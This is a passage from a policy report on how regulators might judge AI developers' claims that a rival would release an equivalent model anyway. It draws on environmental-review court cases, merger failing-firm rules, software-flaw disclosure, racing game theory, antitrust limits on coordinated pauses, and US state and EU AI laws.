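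The Bureau of Land Management made a similar claim when it offered four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases would extend the life of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning their coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The agency concluded that emissions would be much the same without the leases, because power stations would buy their coal elsewhere.

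A federal appeals court rejected that conclusion in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (Briscoe, 2017). E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review* called the ruling the first major circuit court decision to address the theory directly. The court found that the agency had no evidence that other mines could replace 230 million tons a year at a similar price. It also found that the agency had contradicted basic economics by assuming that power companies would burn just as much coal, even though it admitted that the replacement coal would cost more.

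One of the agency's own sources, a 2008 government energy forecast, contained evidence against its position. In a scenario where coal cost 52% more than expected by 2030, the country used 16% less of it. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that each 1% rise in price reduces demand by about 0.3%.

Economists can use such a figure to estimate how much of the lost supply other producers will replace. If a 1% rise in price makes buyers use *d*% less and other producers supply *s*% more, then for a small change the share replaced is roughly

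*s*/(*s* + *d*).

Suppose *d* is 0.3 and *s*, an invented figure, is 0.6. Other mines would then replace about two-thirds of the missing coal, and nobody would burn the remaining third. Replacement is complete only if buyers ignore the price or other producers can expand without limit at the same cost.

The environmental groups that sued had the burden of proof, and their original comments to the agency contained no data against the replacement theory. They still won, because the agency had no data to support it. But the victory had little practical effect, because the court left the leases in force when it ordered a new analysis, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

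The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management went further in a similar argument about oil, concluding that drilling would lower emissions. It approved an Alaskan project called Liberty after calculating that the project would lead to 64.6 million metric tons of emissions, compared with 89.9 million if the oil were left in the ground. The agency explained that replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental rules and would have to travel farther.

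In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (Paez, 2020), another appeals court accepted that an agency may count the emissions from replacement oil, but faulted the agency's model for assuming that foreign consumption would stay the same. Extra oil from the Liberty drilling project would lower world prices slightly, and people abroad would then burn more. The agency replied that the effect was negligible and that it lacked reliable data, but it cited no evidence, and studies in the record had already estimated similar effects for other projects. Paez wrote that the agency must either estimate the foreign emissions or explain thoroughly why it could not. This time the court cancelled the approval.

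#### A court that could refuse the mine itself

The Australian case *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* concerned a proposed coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. The company argued that if Australia did not supply this steelmaking coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, where environmental standards might be lower. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected this argument because the company had not shown that any such mine would open. The court reasoned that those countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. The company had also given no evidence on the prices and supplies that would determine whether other coal could replace its own.

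The court added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative might cause the same impact. This reasoning is persuasive when the alternative is uncertain, but less so when a rival's product is already on sale, because a refusal may then prevent very little.

The judgment also has a weak point. The court found that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for this kind of coal, and concluded from this that the world did not need Rocky Hill. But if those mines would produce more to replace Rocky Hill's coal, at least some of the emissions would happen anyway. A regulator that dismisses a project's benefits because other suppliers would replace it should also discount the harm that blocking it prevents.

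The court refused the mine mainly because of its effects on the town and landscape, and also because of its emissions. It could do so because it was deciding the merits of the mine, not reviewing whether officials had followed the law, as the barrister Walker (2019) explains in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*. In September 2019, a state planning commission rejected the large Bylong coal project on similar climate reasoning, according to *Gloucester Resources case*, an online legal commentary.

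#### Seven County and judicial review

American courts now have less room to question such assumptions. The US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the court ruled 8–0 that a lower court had shown the agency too little deference. The court also held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects at either end of the line.

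The majority held that agencies deserve "substantial deference" on what an environmental study covers and contains. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the decision may have clarified the standard for judicial review, changed it or invented a new one. Three justices would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the agency had no authority over the drilling or refining, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025). Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says that even when a court finds a violation, it need not always cancel the approval while the agency redoes its analysis.

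The Wyoming and Alaska decisions both depended on judges refusing to defer to an agency's economic analysis, so an agency that makes the same assumption after *Seven County* has a better chance of winning. An assumption with no evidence behind it might still fail, because courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. *Seven County* concerns how closely judges check an agency's work, not whether the replacement theory is true. If courts were equally deferential to an AI regulator, outsiders would find it hard to challenge an approval based on a poorly supported competitor claim, and the regulator's own rules of evidence would matter more.

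### Mergers: the failing-firm defence

Competition authorities may block a merger if it would leave customers with too little choice. The companies can raise the failing-firm defence, arguing that one of them is about to collapse, so customers will lose that choice anyway.

The US Merger Guidelines of 2023 set three conditions. The firm must face a grave probability of failure, usually because it will soon be unable to pay its debts. It must have little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy. It must also have made a genuine search for offers that would keep its assets in the market and do less damage to competition, and found no buyer other than the proposed one. Any offer above the assets' liquidation value counts as a reasonable alternative, even if it is far below the merger price.

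The European Commission's 2004 guidelines similarly require that financial trouble would soon force the firm out of the market without the merger, that no less harmful purchase is available, and that the firm's assets would inevitably leave the market if the merger did not happen. In both systems the merging companies have to prove their case, which makes sense because they have the accounts and know which other buyers they approached.

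The US Supreme Court applied the defence strictly in *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969). Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, had agreed in 1940 to set prices jointly and share their profits. One of them, the *Citizen*, was losing money at the time, but the court rejected the defence because the paper's owners had not been about to close it and had not tried to sell it to anyone else. Congress responded the next year with a law that allowed some struggling newspapers to make such agreements, and the *Citizen* stayed in print until 2009.

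The answer can change over time, as two European decisions show. In January 2011 the European Commission blocked a merger between the Greek airlines Aegean and Olympic, which together had more than 90% of the domestic market. In October 2013 it approved Aegean's purchase of Olympic, having concluded that Olympic would soon close, that no other credible buyer existed and that Aegean would take over most of Olympic's market anyway. Blocking the merger in 2011 had preserved competition between the airlines while Olympic could still operate.

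### Software flaws: will someone else find it?

A government agency that discovers a software flaw can report it to the software's maker for repair, or keep it secret and use it for spying. If the agency keeps it secret, everyone who uses the software is exposed if someone else finds the flaw. The decision depends partly on how soon others will find it, much as a forecast claim about AI depends on how soon others will have the same system. US agencies jointly weigh how likely others are to find the flaw, under rules the White House published in 2017, but no applicant has to prove that they will.

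Two studies published that year reached quite different estimates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 secret flaws for which a private group had built working attacks, and estimated that other people would find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL, and estimated that at least two people independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

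If the rates stayed constant, others would find half of the flaws in about 12 years at RAND's rate and in three to four years at the higher one. The studies differ mainly because they counted different things, and neither figure is a general rate for all software. RAND recorded a match only when someone disclosed the flaw publicly, so it missed any that another spy agency had found and kept quiet. The flaws it studied also came from specialists who wanted them to stay secret, and may have been unusually hard to find. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers. Many researchers search Chrome and Android for rewards, often with similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws.

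Both also predate AI models that can find flaws at scale. If thousands of people run the same model on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often.

A secret can leak before anyone else discovers it independently. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool, EternalBlue. In May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch. An estimate of how often others find the same flaw would not have included the chance of a leak. A regulator judging an AI forecast should likewise consider that someone may steal a model before any rival builds an equivalent.

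| Regime | What the claim says | Who has to support it | Main evidence | Result in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | Foreign buyers can get the item elsewhere | The exporter begins, then officials add their own evidence | Product comparisons, sales and production records | Control on plasma etchers lifted in 2015, with new controls on advanced ones in 2023 |
| US environmental review | Other producers will replace the fuel | The agency explains its assumption, and challengers must show that it is unreasonable | Prices, supply and demand | Wyoming leases stayed in force; the Alaskan approval did not |
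| New South Wales planning | Mines abroad will replace the coal | The mining company | Proof that substitute mines would open | Mine refused, with emissions as one reason |
| Merger control | The firm will disappear anyway | The merging companies | Accounts and a genuine search for other buyers | Tucson newspapers lost in 1969; Greek airlines won in 2013 |
| Secret software flaws | Someone else will find the flaw | Nobody in particular | Rates of rediscovery | EternalBlue leaked before WannaCry |

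### What an AI regulator can borrow

The export rules are the most useful model for testing an availability claim. Their test of quality includes any attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, so an AI regulator that used the same wording could treat a rival's stronger safeguards as a reason to reject the comparison. It could also copy the limit on what a successful exporter receives. An applicant that pointed to a rival's monitored public service could then win approval only for a monitored public service.

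The override would be useful when a claim is true but the danger is severe. A regulator could refuse the release for a fixed period while it tried to have the rival's model withdrawn or better protected. This might work if the rival still controls its model, but not if it has published the weights.

A regulator could adopt merger control's requirement to look for a less harmful alternative. A failing firm has to seek other buyers before it can sell to its closest competitor. A regulator could similarly require an AI applicant to show that it had seriously considered a narrower release, such as access for selected partners, and to explain why that would not provide most of the benefit. The two Greek decisions also support refusing a release now and reconsidering when the rival arrives.

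In the Alaskan case, the drilling agency counted the dirtier oil that Liberty would displace but left out the extra oil that people would burn because of the project. An AI applicant who says that its safer model will replace a rival's more dangerous one could make the same mistake by counting the users it would draw from the rival and ignoring new users. Fradkin's finding that two Google models seemed to bring in new demand suggests that this omission could be large.

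### Where the comparison fails

The replacement theory failed in the Wyoming case because coal is expensive to dig up and move. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, another copy costs almost nothing, so *s* in the formula is very large and the share replaced approaches 100%. This also means the export rules' questions about factory capacity and stocks are of little use for an open-weight model. A rival that runs its model as a service still needs chips and electricity for each new user, but it may be able to expand without raising its price. An AI regulator therefore cannot assume that a refusal will reduce misuse by making the capability more expensive. It needs evidence of other obstacles, such as the rival's safeguards or attackers' ignorance of its model.

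The quality of AI models is also harder to compare. An engineer can measure how precisely an etching machine cuts and expect much the same result next week. An AI model's results are much less stable, so the brochures and trade magazines that the export rules accept as supporting evidence would be of little use.

The biggest difference is speed. A coal mine runs for decades and an airline may take years to fail, but open-weight developers have recently been about four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking tasks. If the median wait for a rival is four months, there is a 50% chance that one will arrive during the four months that the export rules allow for a decision, so a finding that no rival exists could be out of date on the day it is published. An AI regulator would need to decide within weeks and set an expiry date for each finding. The export rules let officials revisit a finding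 when conditions change, but set no schedule for reviews.

Even with a fast procedure, forecast claims would be hard to prove. A failing firm can show the authorities its own accounts, but an AI applicant has to prove what another company will do without seeing that company's plans. If the applicant bore the whole burden of proof, the regulator would reject some true claims because only the rival has the evidence. To avoid this, the regulator would need the power to question the rival.

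## What happens when every developer makes the claim

The calculations so far were for one applicant at a time, with its rival's behaviour taken as given. But the rival can also apply for approval and defend its own release by pointing to the applicant's.

### Two true claims and a bad result

Suppose developers A and B have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each can release its model or hold it back. The numbers below show how much each developer likes the result, counting both its profits and the danger to the world. A's number comes first.

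| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had released. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

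Now suppose criminals carry out 20 extra attacks a year if either or both models are available, because one model gives them all the help they need. A tells the regulator that refusing its model would prevent nothing, since criminals would use B's. B says the same about A's. Each claim is true if the other developer is going to release. A regulator that considers the applications one at a time will therefore approve both, and there will be 20 attacks that it could have prevented by refusing both.

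A rule that penalizes either developer for releasing changes the result. Releasing gives a developer 1 point more than holding back, whatever the other does, so any penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice. With a penalty of 2, if the other developer holds back, a developer gets 2 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the other releases, it gets −1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore hold back, and neither is penalized. But if the penalty applies only to A, then A holds back, B releases, and criminals carry out the same 20 attacks with B's model.

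All this depends on the payoffs. If the threat of lawsuits cut the reward for releasing alone from 4 to 2, each developer would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and they would need reassurance more than a penalty. If both thought the danger was exaggerated, they might prefer that everyone release. They would then have no dilemma, though the public might still be worse off.

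Some people at these companies describe their situation much as the table does. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In the statement, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

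A regulator can ask an applicant whether it would accept a refusal that applied equally to all its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone. An applicant that would not accept such a refusal has another objection, such as the benefits its customers would lose, and should argue for that instead of relying on its rivals' behaviour.

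### Rivals the regulator can stop and rivals it cannot

When a rival needs the same regulator's approval, the competitor claim is partly a prediction of the regulator's later decision. Suppose developer A says developer B will release a similar model in six months. B can do that only if the regulator approves B's model. If the regulator approves A's model for this reason, B can apply the next day and truthfully say that A's model is already available. If the regulator accepts that argument too, it will have approved each model because of a release it could have prevented.

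Suppose an applicant says there is an 80% chance that a rival will release the same capability within six months. It names two domestic rivals, each with a 50% chance, and a foreign one with a 20% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 80%. But if the regulator is able and willing to hold back both domestic rivals, only the foreign rival's 20% chance remains.

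The regulator shouldn't put the chance that domestic rivals would release the AI at zero just because it has the legal power to refuse them. A court might overturn its decision, or a new government might replace its officials. The regulator should ask what it would actually do with a rival's application, and it can make the answer more reliable by deciding similar applications together.

The regulator needs to forecast a foreign developer's behavior separately, because it usually cannot stop that developer from releasing a model. It may be able to keep the model off domestic hosting services, which would make the model less convenient for some attackers to use.

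The competitor claim is most convincing for open-weight models that are already published, because they can't be withdrawn, wherever their developers are. It is less convincing for the next open-weight model, because its developer may still be persuaded to hold it back or protect it better.

### Whether restraint hands the lead to a foreign developer

Critics of domestic restraint fear a penalty that applies only to A. If one country holds its developers back, a foreign developer with weaker safeguards could take the lead. Criminals using the foreign model would then face defenders who have only older models.

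ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this possibility less likely than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider saves effort by following close behind another. Chinese developers draft when they train on American models' answers, reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, or benefit from stolen secrets.

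Suppose American developers keep building at the same speed but release each model six months later. If Chinese developers are unaffected, the American lead in publicly available models shrinks from about 6.5 months to half a month. If Chinese developers lose six months of progress because they have less to copy, that lead stays at 6.5 months, while the lead in the best models, including unreleased ones, grows to 12.5 months. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the lead that includes unreleased models and perhaps widen it.

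Limits on development itself are riskier. According to ChinaTalk, restricting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Even a short slowdown shrinks it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he called a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead that long.

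Repeated delays could use up the rest of the lead. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow down, an American lead of six to 12 months would last two to six generations. This calculation is pessimistic, because American developers could do other work while they waited and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

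The fear of losing the lead is a weak argument against a release delay shorter than the lead. It is a stronger argument against an indefinite refusal or a permanent limit on development. Both conclusions depend on estimates of how much Chinese developers gain from the leading developer's releases. Holding back a release would not stop theft or the spread of ideas between researchers. An applicant that uses this argument should say how long the lead is, how much refusing would shorten it, and why the foreign developer's safeguards would be worse.

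### Models of racing developers

Economists and philosophers have studied more detailed versions of the game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

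Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

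Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
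| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. A regulator that tests developers' claims about their competitors will learn a lot about each developer's progress, so it should be careful about what it tells the others.

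The percentages in the table are not estimates of real risk. In the model, no regulator penalises a team that cuts its precautions, and only the winner's AI matters, whereas real developers have AIs on sale at the same time.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies how two competing firms decide when to release AI models that improve over time. Better models do less harm, but the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market, so both release too early. In Qi's main example, the first firm gets 70% of the market and both release at time 0.38, although the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78. A minimum quality standard can delay it to 2.64, because neither firm can then get ahead by releasing a worse model. Adding more firms makes all of them release earlier.

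Qi also reports that mandatory delays backfire. If a firm has to announce that its model is finished, stop improving it and then wait for a fixed period, Qi says the firm will announce earlier by the length of the wait. It will then release a worse model on the same date as it would have without the rule.

The algebra in Qi's appendix does not support this. A delay reduces the payoffs from going first and from following by the same factor, which cancels out. Firms should therefore finish the same models at the same time as they would without the rule, and release them later. In Qi's example, early release leaves society worse off than no release, so postponing it would slightly reduce the loss.

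Qi accepts that a delay would not backfire if firms could keep improving their models during it. A regulator can avoid the problem by letting developers strengthen their safeguards while they wait, then testing the new version. The assumption that better models do less harm is also doubtful for the cases in this report. It may be true of a chatbot that gives medical advice, but a model that gets better at hacking could do more harm.

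### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can release dangerous models too often even if none of them cares about profit. Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them releases its model is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one does.

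When several well-meaning people can each take the same action, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best. The person who acts is usually the one who has most underestimated the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

The competitor claim can spread such a mistake. Each of the five developers can honestly say there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will release. Once one does, the rest can point to an actual release to justify their own. The claim is then true, but only because one developer misjudged the danger, and it is not evidence that the first release was safe.

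Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. For example, developers could release the AI only if at least three of the five judged it safe. The chance of a wrong release would then fall from 41% to 0.9%. But if the five use the same tests and share the same blind spots, their mistakes will not be independent, and a vote will help much less.

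Group decisions can also block good releases. If all five developers had to agree, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous, they would block it 41% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support conformity. This is a reason for a regulator to hear from several independent evaluators, but it does not justify letting the most confident developer decide for everyone, especially when the release is permanent.

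### Ways to hold several developers to the same rule

The most direct response is a joint hold, in which the regulator blocks the release of every model above a stated capability level until a fixed date. This stops domestic applicants from citing each other as rivals who would release anyway. It also delays the benefits for everyone, including defenders, unless the regulator lets selected partners use the models in the meantime. A joint hold is most useful when no foreign rival is likely to release a comparable model before that date.

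A regulator that is unsure about foreign rivals can refuse a release now and reconsider it when an equivalent foreign model arrives. But one foreign release could free every domestic applicant to release at the same time, much as Williams and colleagues fear that a single defector could lead many companies to weaken their safeguards together. The limit borrowed from the export rules would help, because it would stop applicants from going beyond the foreign rival's stage of release.

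Conditional promises can also work between developers if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B agree to hold back each new dangerous model, and if either breaks the agreement, the other will release in every later round. A developer gets 3 per round while both keep the agreement, but one that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every round afterwards. Keeping it is worthwhile if a developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The agreement fails if the developers cannot detect a breach, or if a single release is valuable enough to justify one.

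Shared safeguards let honest users keep using the models. Suppose the safeguards would stop three-quarters of the 20 attacks. If only A adopts them, the criminals move to B and all 20 attacks still happen. If both A and B have to adopt them, 5 attacks happen. Shared safeguards are usually a better choice than a joint hold when they work and the developers keep control of the weights.

An international agreement is the only one of these responses that could also hold back foreign developers, but it is the hardest to reach and to check. An agreement about releases should be easier to monitor than one about training, because a public release is visible to everyone and a training run may not be. But if a country breaks the agreement and lets a developer publish a model's weights, the other countries cannot undo the damage.

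Governments have taken only small steps towards such an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House plans for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help the two countries respond to an accident, but it does not commit either to holding back a model. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

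### Why developers cannot simply agree to wait

Even if developers would all be better off waiting, United States competition law makes it risky for them to agree to wait. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

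The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, much higher if they sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. But the features that would make a pause reliable, such as duties to notify and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

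Safety may not be a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

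Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law already allows it. He may be right about sharing information on threats, which a 2014 government policy statement covers for cybersecurity. But that statement does not settle whether companies may agree on when to release their products.

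Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to wait would largely remove the problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning favours a joint hold that a regulator imposes under its statutory powers over one that companies negotiate privately.

### The dispute over pacing

The public debate about slowing AI in late 2026 was largely about who should impose limits on whom. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support.

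Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. Huamani reports that the subscribers accuse the four of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not amount to one.

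Other critics questioned the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and had cited his company's delay of its Muse model.

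The US government preferred voluntary measures, and on 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. Early experience with evaluators suggests that such promises are hard to verify. According to thezvi, companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for legislation. His proposals include independent audits, the waiting period between generations of models, and a government power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. According to Ya Libnan, he argued that every company would comply only if the law required it. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

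Anthropic also acted alone, postponing the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and pushing back its releases. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, although smaller research projects continued. This shows that a leading developer can hold back without a guarantee that its rivals will follow. Whether the delay prevents any harm depends on how Anthropic uses the time and on whether rivals release similar models in the meantime.

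David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. His objection has some force against a rule that imposes the same audits on every small custom model. A regulator could partly answer it by applying the rule only to models that test above a set level of dangerous capability. Exempting small companies entirely would be unsafe, because one of them could publish a dangerous model, and every larger developer could then cite that model in its own application.

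## What current laws and proposals for release approval say

A regulator can delay, restrict or refuse a release only if a law gives it that power, and few laws do. As of December 2026, no American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. The European Union can restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve releases in advance. Developers therefore seldom have to argue to an official, before a release, that a rival would release the same AI anyway. That claim is more likely to affect how a law defines a dangerous model, or what a developer writes into its own safety rules.

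### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by CCIA, an association of technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

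SB 1047 addressed part of the competitor claim in its definition of harm, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a "covered model". Most covered models took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer could therefore have cited a rival's smaller, uncovered model to excuse its own, but not an equally large one.

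California's replacement, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, closed this gap. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information only if people can find that information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, regardless of cost. The baseline for information is therefore what people could find without foundation models, for example in libraries or on websites.

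Under SB 53, developers decide whether to release a model and no official can refuse, so the law does not use this baseline to approve releases. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A developer can still write a competitor clause into its framework. With a clause like OpenAI's, it could lower its safeguards in response to a rival and comply with SB 53, as long as it met the conditions it had set for itself. No official would have to accept its evidence about the rival. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption would protect many developers that had merely underrated a rival's safeguards.

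New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer contains the ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls both states' approach "trust but verify".

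Illinois has since enacted SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends this approach as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics of the California law say it could burden developers and slow innovation. For judging competitor claims, however, the main problem is that a developer can rely on such a claim without anyone outside the company testing it.

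### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

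A developer above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must provide evidence, and the European Commission can reject the argument. A competitor claim would be a weak argument here. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models as a group, so showing that a rival has the same dangerous ability would help confirm that the developer's model belongs in that group.

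The Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its only clear rule about open models concerns security. A developer need not meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's provision on weight theft follows the same reasoning.

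The exemption applies only if the model is less capable than one whose open weights are already available. An equally capable model does not qualify, and neither does one that is weaker only than a rival's closed model. The developer also cannot rely on a forecast that a rival will release open weights.

The Code has no matching exemption for safety. Developers set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if a model meets them. They may do less testing if a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", but they must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The poorly protected rival models that applicants usually cite would not qualify. Even a safe rival model would be hard to use as a reference, because developers seldom know much about how each other's models work internally.

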